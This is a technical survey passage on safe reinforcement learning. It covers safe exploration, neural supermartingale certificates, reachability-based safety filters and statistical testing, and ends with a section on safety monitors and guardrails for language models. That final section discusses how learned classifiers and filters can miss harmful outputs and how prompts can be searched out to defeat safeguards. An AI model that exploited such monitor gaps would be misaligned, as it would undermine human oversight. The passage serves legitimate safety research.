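*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. Many learning algorithms assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is rarely useful for physical systems, which usually break before they have explored enough. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. They show that working with the full set of these policies is NP-hard, and give an efficient algorithm that searches only part of it. The algorithm is safe but may miss the best way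 to explore. In their experiments, which include exploring Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the ability to return with learning which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), and the agent may visit only states where r(s) is at least a threshold h. It can take noisy measurements of r in the states it visits. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, needs a good deal of prior knowledge:

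- The model is finite and deterministic, and the agent knows all its transitions.
- The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move around within.
- The safety value is smooth. In particular, the designer knows a Lipschitz constant L, so the values of two states at distance d differ by at most Ld.

The algorithm also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's values at new points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The designer must choose a measure of similarity between states, called a kernel, and know a bound on how irregular r can be relative to it. For each state s, the algorithm can then compute an interval from l(s) to u(s) that contains the true value of r with high probability.

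Each round has four steps:

1. Certify every state s for which some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h.
2. Keep only the certified states that the agent can reach from the current set in one step, and from which it can return to that set through certified states.
3. Find the states in the new set where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify at least one more state.
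4. Travel to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, measure r there and update the intervals.

The algorithm stops when no such state remains, or when all their intervals are at most ε wide.

Suppose a rover is at the end of a straight track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, one metre apart. The threshold is 0, and L is 1 per metre. At position 0, the interval for r is 2.5 to 3.5, so positions 1 and 2 must be safe. At position 2, the rover measures again and gets an interval of 1.3 to 2.3, which certifies position 3. At position 3, the interval is 0.4 to 1.4, but certifying position 4 would take a lower limit of at least 1. The rover takes more measurements and finds that r is about 0.9 at position 3, so it stops, even though position 4 may be safe.

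The second step matters if the track includes a one-way drop. The ground below might be safe, but the rover is not allowed to go there unless it can get back through certified states. In the ledge example, the corresponding rule would forbid "go", because no action on the slope is certain to bring the walker back.

The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state or gets stuck. The final set also includes every state that any method could certify in this way from measurements accurate to within ε. Turchetta and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on digital terrain models, where a rover has to explore an unknown map.

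The example with two environments lacked a smoothness assumption, which lets the agent use measurements in safe places to learn about places it has not visited. The guarantee depends on this assumption. If the ground drops more steeply than L allows, the algorithm can certify an unsafe state. But if the designer chooses a very large L as a precaution, the agent may never leave its starting set.

SafeMDP maps the safe region without trying to earn reward. Wachi and Sui's (2020) algorithm SNO-MDP, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, first expands the certified region and then optimises the total reward inside it. It makes similar assumptions about safety and also assumes that the reward is smooth. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and its final policy is nearly optimal.

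Certifying the whole region can waste time if the best rewards are near the start, so they also give a method for ending the first stage early while keeping both guarantees. The method uses a second, optimistic set of every state that may still turn out to be safe. They test the algorithm in an artificial environment and in a simulation based on real Martian terrain data.

### Accepting failures and counting them

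If the agent can start again after a failure, the designer can aim to limit the number of failures rather than prevent them all. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), for example, allows the agent some exposure to danger so that it can learn a policy that is safe with probability one.

A simple rule shows why a finite number of failures can be enough. The agent records every transition it observes. It bans an action in a state once that action has led to a failure or to a doomed state, meaning one where every action is banned. It chooses only among the actions it has not banned, if any remain.

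Suppose every episode starts in the viability kernel. The rule never bans an action that is certain to keep the process in the kernel, so a state in the kernel never becomes doomed. Every trajectory that fails therefore includes a first step from a state that is not doomed to one that is doomed or unsafe. The agent took that step with an action it had not yet banned, and now bans it. Each failure adds at least one ban, so the number of failures cannot exceed the number of state–action pairs.

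In the ledge example, a walker that starts on flat ground falls at most twice. After the first fall, the ledge counts as doomed, and the walker bans the action that took it there from the slope. When the other action later leads to the ledge, the walker bans that too. The slope then counts as doomed, so the walker also bans "go". It may fall a second time on this trip, but after that it always stays on flat ground.

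For this approach, the agent only needs to know that the model is finite, that it can recognise a failure, and that each new episode starts in the kernel. But it cannot tell when it has found all the dangerous actions. If the walker slipped on "return" only once in a million attempts, it might go on using that action for years. The count of failures would still be at most two, but the policy would not yet be safe with probability one. The designer therefore still has to check the finished policy, which the next section covers. The approach is also unsuitable if even one failure is unacceptable.

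### Starting from a safe baseline policy

Another common assumption is that the agent starts with a safe policy and tries to improve it. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes that the agent knows such a policy and its expected cost, which is strictly below the budget. The agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, yet the policy it uses in every episode must meet the budget. The paper notes that this would be difficult early in learning without such a policy.

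The agent has room to explore when the baseline is safer than the limit requires. In the example with a known safe action, suppose the agent may fail with probability at most 0.1 per episode. It can wait with probability 0.9 and try left with probability 0.1. This meets the limit even if left is fatal, and the agent finds out whether it is after ten episodes on average. If the limit were zero, it could never try left. As the agent collects data, it can switch to policies that would meet the limit even under the worst-case model consistent with that data.

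Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, apply this idea to reach-avoid problems. Each episode ends when the process reaches a goal or a forbidden state, and the probability of ending in a forbidden state may be at most p. Their algorithm uses a linear programme over occupation measures and estimates the transition probabilities as it learns. They report that, with high confidence, it stays within the limit during learning.

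They also derive a baseline policy instead of assuming that one is available. The derivation uses safe actions, defined as those that cannot lead directly to a forbidden state. The proxy set consists of the states from which the process can enter a forbidden state in one step. The agent can use the baseline in these states and explore more freely elsewhere.

The method assumes that every state in the proxy set has a safe action. A policy that always takes that action can never fail, so the method applies only where the agent could avoid all risk from every starting state. The ledge example does not qualify, because the ledge has no safe action. The method also needs a known upper limit on episode length under any policy. The ledge example has no such limit, since a walker can go back and forth between the slope and the ledge for any number of steps.

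Mazumdar and colleagues justify ending each episode at a random time with a lemma about unsafe states that the process cannot leave. They claim that even if a policy keeps the probability of being in such a state within a limit at every moment, it will eventually reach that state with probability one. Their proof assumes the same positive risk at every step, and the cautious walker who starts on the slope shows that the claim is false. This walker has at most a 0.053 chance of being in "fallen" at any moment, and never falls with probability 0.947.

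## What can be proved about a policy once it has been learned?

Most learning algorithms produce a policy without a proof that it is safe, so the designer has to check it. This is in one respect easier than finding a safe policy, because with the policy fixed there are no actions left to choose, and the controlled process becomes an ordinary Markov process. In a finite model, the designer can then find its failure probabilities by solving linear equations, as shown earlier.

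A learned policy is hard to certify because it is usually a neural network acting on continuous states. From state x, the next state is f(x, π(x), w), where π is the network and w is random noise. Grids are impractical when there are many variables, and the sum-of-squares search needs polynomial dynamics, which a network in the control loop generally rules out. Researchers have therefore started to use a second neural network as the certificate.

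### A certificate for reaching a target safely

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, trained networks to certify that a system stabilises with probability one, and to bound how long this takes. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended the method to reach-avoid problems. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function V that meets four conditions for a required probability p:

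- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, E[V(next state) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε in every state outside the target where V(x) < 1/(1 − p).

From every starting state, the process then reaches the target before the unsafe set with probability at least p.

In the ledge example, suppose the cautious walker starts on the slope, the target is flat ground, and p is 0.9. These values meet all four conditions with ε = 0.4:

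| State | V | Average V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | no test needed |
| Slope | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Ledge | 6 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Fallen | 10 | no test needed |

We can prove the bound by stopping the process when it reaches the target or when V reaches 1/(1 − p). Until then, V falls on average, so the supermartingale inequality from the section on certificates applies. V starts at 1 or less, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p.

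The process also stops with probability one. V decreases by at least ε per step on average and never becomes negative, so the process stops after at most 1/ε steps on average, or 2.5 in this example. With probability at least p, it stops in the target. The exact probability of stopping in the target is 18/19 here, and the four conditions are enough to prove any p below that.

If there is no target and ε is zero, the conditions reduce to the ordinary safety certificate, apart from a change of scale.

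### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues find the policy and the certificate together:

1. Train a policy with PPO, giving a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. Train a second network to act as V. Its loss measures how far V violates the conditions at a finite set of points, and also penalises steep networks.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If they hold, stop. Otherwise, add the points where the check failed to the training set, retrain both networks, refine the grid and return to step 3.

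Training only enforces the conditions at sampled points, so the proof comes entirely from step 3. The output layer of V ensures that V is never negative. To check the conditions on the starting and unsafe states, the verifier divides the space into cells and passes each cell through the network as a set of intervals, which bounds V throughout the cell.

The fourth condition is harder to check because it involves an average over the next state. The verifier tests a stricter condition at each grid point:

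E[V(next state) | x] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the present state by τ changes V(x) by at most L_Vτ. It also changes the action by at most L_πτ, so the next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ and the next value of V by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The two bounds on the change in V add up to τK, so if a grid point passes the check with this margin, the condition also holds at every state within τ of it.

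For example, if L_V is 10, L_f is 1 and L_π is 2, then K is 40. With τ = 0.001, the average has to fall by more than 0.04 at each grid point. Covering a square with sides of length 2 with this τ takes 4 million points, and covering a cube with sides of the same length takes 27 billion.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two state variables each, with a time limit of three hours. They compared it with a simpler approach that first learns a certificate for reaching the target and only then works out what it implies about safety. The table gives the highest reach-avoid probability that each approach could prove:

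| Task | Safety considered afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% |

The loop may change the policy that PPO produced before certifying it. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started from policies with little training. When they kept the policy fixed and trained only the certificate, the method failed on all three tasks. When they trained both, it proved 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance but still failed on the pendulum. As with polynomial certificates, a failed search does not show that a policy is unsafe.

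### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

High probabilities require steep certificates. At p = 0.999999, V has to rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. This makes L_V large, so the grid has to be extremely fine.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to represent the logarithm of V instead. It only has to rise from 0 to 13.8 for the same probability. The condition on the average becomes:

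log E[exp(V(next state)) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε

If a function meets the new conditions, its exponential is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the guarantee is the same. In an example with p = 0.9999, the new test allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

They also compute tighter upper bounds on Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify a change in its input. This can overestimate the constant, because the change that one layer amplifies most may have little effect on the next. Weighting each unit by its influence on later layers removes some of the overestimate. Together with a second refinement, this lowers the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4.

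On four tasks with two state variables, the method proved a reach-avoid probability of 99.9999 percent in average times of 42 to 175 seconds, not counting the initial training of the policy. A reimplementation of the earlier method reached 99.9 percent on the easiest task and 80 percent on two others, but could not prove any bound on the fourth within 30 minutes.

With three state variables, the new method proved a probability of 99.9999 percent for one task in about 450 seconds and 99.99 percent for another in about 400 seconds. With four, it proved 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. The required probability now has little effect on the running time, but the number of state variables still limits the method.

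### Proof by training, and certificates with gaps

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the check into the training loss. They study systems in continuous time with Brownian noise. For each cell of a partition, the program calculates an upper limit on how far the certificate violates each condition anywhere in that cell. The loss is the sum of these limits, so if it reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no further check. The program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges others to save memory. The method works for systems with up to five state variables, and it can train a policy and a certificate together. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, also use a loss that guarantees the certificate is valid when it reaches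 zero.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the partition with random samples of the state. They train only the last layer of the certificate, so the problem becomes a linear programme that can handle many samples. This works for at least ten state variables, but the guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region of small probability under the sampling distribution.

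That region can matter a great deal even if it is small. Suppose flat ground makes up 0.1 percent of the sampled area in the ledge example, and a walker there falls with probability 0.001 per step. A cautious walker spends most of the time on flat ground and eventually falls with probability one. But the scores from the section on certificates pass every test outside flat ground, and they seem to prove that such a walker on the slope falls with probability at most 6 percent. Taking more samples shrinks the region but doesn't show how often the process visits it.

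*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) derives certificates from the value functions that reinforcement learning already estimates. If a policy is certain to reach a target and stay there, and earns a reward of 1 for every step in the target, its discounted value rises on average as it approaches the target. The difference between the maximum possible value and this value therefore falls on average, and it is a valid certificate if the expected time to reach the target is bounded. The result also covers more general long-run requirements, but only those that the policy meets with probability one. The experiments use finite grid worlds and exact value functions, so a designer with a learned value function still has to check that it meets the certificate conditions.

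*LLM2Cert* (2026) points out that the soundness of learner-verifier methods depends on the final verifier. If the verifier leaves out a small neighbourhood or rounds numbers, it may prove a different statement from the one the designer wanted.

### Learning how close the system will come to failure

Another line of work starts from a safety margin l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in unsafe states. For deterministic dynamics, the safety value V(x) is the lowest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best to keep that margin high. It satisfies:

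V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the viability kernel, the largest set from which the controller can stay safe. Control theorists call this way of finding the set Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Numerical methods compute V accurately when there are few state variables, while reinforcement learning suits larger systems and those that engineers can only observe from outside.

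Like the equation for lasting safety in an earlier section, this one can have many solutions, which makes it awkward to learn from. For a state the system never leaves, it reduces to V = min{l, V}, which every number up to l satisfies. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the equation does not define a contraction, meaning an update that always brings two different estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a discount factor γ in 2019:

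V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}

This equation has one solution, and each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the original value as γ approaches one.

For any fixed γ below one, however, the sign of V can be wrong. Suppose a system's margin is 1 until it crashes k steps from now, and −0.5 from then on. No action can prevent the crash, so the true safety value is −0.5. The discounted value is 1 − 1.5γᵏ, which is positive if the crash is at least four steps away for γ = 0.9, or at least 41 steps away for γ = 0.99. A controller that relies on the sign may therefore intervene only after the crash has become unavoidable.

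*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) notes that some discounted methods change the meaning of reachability in this way. It proposes an update rule that keeps the boundary between the two sets of states in the right place and is still suitable for reinforcement learning.

#### Reaching a target

Learning can also cover reach-avoid problems. If g(x) is positive inside the target, the undiscounted equation for deterministic dynamics is:

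V(x) = min{l(x), max{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}}

The intended value is positive if the controller can reach the target while the safety margin remains positive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different value, which assigns βᵏ to a run that first reaches the target safely at step k and 0 to a run that fails. Discounting reduces the value of late arrivals but never to zero, so the value of any fixed policy is positive exactly where that policy has some chance of reaching the target safely.

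This value is still useful when the dynamics are random, because it never exceeds the probability of safe arrival. With β = 0.9, a cautious walker on the slope has a value of 0.844 for reaching flat ground, while the true probability is 0.947.

#### Filters built on learned values

Wang and colleagues describe the two main parts of a safety filter as a monitor that decides whether a proposed action is safe and a fallback policy that takes over when it isn't. A safety value can supply both. Some filters switch completely to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, which can make the motion jerky. Others choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the safety value is exact and the system starts in the safe set, the fallback always has a safe action available.

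This argument fails with a learned value. Suppose the learned value is within e of the true safety value in every state, and the fallback picks the action whose next state has the highest learned value. An error of e in each of the two values it compares can make it choose an action that lowers the true value by up to 2e, so the guarantee weakens at every step. If the true value starts at 1 and e is 0.01, this bound guarantees safety for 50 steps. The designer usually doesn't know e for a neural network.

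The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that good estimates need many samples, so safety is hard to guarantee when the system can attempt the task only a few times.

Checking a weaker property than accuracy can restore the guarantee. Suppose that, in every state where the learned value is at least zero, the margin l is also at least zero and some action keeps the learned value at least zero. These states then form a controlled invariant set, however far the learned value is from the true one. A verifier can test these conditions on a grid with Lipschitz margins, as in the learner-verifier loop. If the learned set is smaller than the viability kernel, the filter will be too cautious but still safe.

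Random dynamics cause a separate problem. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the discounted equation that averages the value over next states, but an average margin is not a probability of safety. In the ledge example, suppose the margins are 10 on flat ground, 5 on the slope, 1 on the ledge and −1 after a fall. Without discounting, the ledge then has a value of 1, which looks safe although half the walkers there fall at the next step. Changing the margin after a fall to −6 lowers the ledge's value to −0.5, although walkers are just as likely to fall.

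The designer can obtain a probability by replacing the margins with labels of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, as in the fixed-horizon recursion. The estimates may still be wrong, so a guarantee also needs a valid bound, such as one from a supermartingale certificate that passes its checks.

### What test runs can establish

The simplest way to assess a finished policy is to run it many times and count the failures. If its true probability of failure is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

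q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's failure probability is about 0.001. One failure among those runs would raise it to about 0.0016. The calculation works for any network and any number of state variables, and it doesn't need a formula for the dynamics.

The bound applies only to the distribution of starting states in the test, so the risk from a particular state can be much higher. Suppose the cautious walker starts on the ledge in one run in 2,000 and has a 53 percent chance of falling from there. In all other runs, it starts on flat ground and stays there forever. The overall probability of falling is then about 0.00026, so 3,000 runs will produce no falls about 45 percent of the time.

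It also applies only to the tested horizon. If each run lasts 100 steps, a policy that always fails at step 101 will pass every test.

The designer must also choose the policy before running the test. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each fail with probability 0.001, tests each one 3,000 times and keeps any that never fail. At least one policy has about a 64 percent chance of passing. Before claiming a 95 percent confidence bound, the team has to test its chosen policy again with new runs, or correct for having tested 20.

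A certificate covers different ground:

| | Test runs without a failure | Valid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | An average over the tested distribution | Every state in a chosen set |
| Horizon | The length of the tests | Can be unlimited |
| Knowledge required | Independent runs under the conditions of use | The dynamics and noise, or limits on them |
| Chance of a wrong bound | Up to 5% at 95% confidence | None if the model and check are correct |
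| Main cost | More runs for rarer failures | More computation for more state variables |

An engineer would need about three million runs without a failure to show by testing that a policy fails less than once in a million runs. Badings and colleagues proved bounds of this size in minutes, but only for small systems with known dynamics. If the simulator is wrong, both simulated testing and proof can give a bound that does not hold on the real machine. Tests on the machine itself avoid this problem, but they take longer and may cause damage.

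### Language models

Text generation by a language model can also be treated as a controlled process. The state is the prompt and the response so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the new state is the old text with that token added. The transitions are known exactly, but deciding which texts are unsafe is hard because no simple formula separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

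*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) changes how a model chooses its response without retraining it. The method minimises a task cost subject to a safety budget d:

Σₜ γᵗ C_safe(text so far, next token) ≤ d with probability one

Like the work of Sootla and colleagues on budgets, the method adds the remaining budget to the state and assigns infinite cost to any response that exceeds it. An optimal policy with finite cost therefore stays within the budget with probability one. The paper also proves that solving the problem in the model's latent space, the space of its internal numerical representations, is enough to solve the original problem.

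If responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so the guarantee covers every response the policy can produce. But it limits the cost C_safe rather than harm, so a harmful response with a cost of zero meets any budget. If γ is below one, harmful tokens late in a long response also count for less.

Searching for a response with a low cost can make mistakes in the cost function matter more. Suppose a learned classifier misses 1 percent of harmful responses, and the model generates 100 candidates that are all harmful. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one candidate passes, and the search will then select a harmful response that satisfies the constraint.

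*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to the latent space of a language model. A classifier trained on safety datasets supplies the margin l, which is negative for harmful responses. The goal is to find the backward reachable tube, the set of latent states from which every available control leads to a harmful state within a fixed number of steps. These states are much like those outside the viability kernel. With this set, a monitor could intervene before the harmful text appears. An error in the classifier shifts the boundary of the failure set and therefore the boundary of the tube.

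*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) extends safety filters to language-model agents. Many guardrails block a proposed output if it looks unsafe. The paper's filter predicts the consequences of an action in a learned latent space and replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety. It can be added to different agents without retraining them. The paper reports that in simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks, the filter improved both safety and task performance compared with guardrails that only flag and block.

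An agent's next state depends on other people, websites and machines as well as on its own output, so the transitions are no longer known exactly. The paper assumes that simulators can reliably signal whether an outcome was safe, which it describes as still an open problem for many tasks. Its guardrails also work for only one fixed definition of safety at a time.

Statistical tests of such systems also depend on a judge. If a classifier finds no harmful responses to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of *detected* harm is about 0.3 percent. If the classifier detects only one in ten harmful responses, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent. The bound does not apply to users who search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, because their prompts are not drawn from the test distribution.
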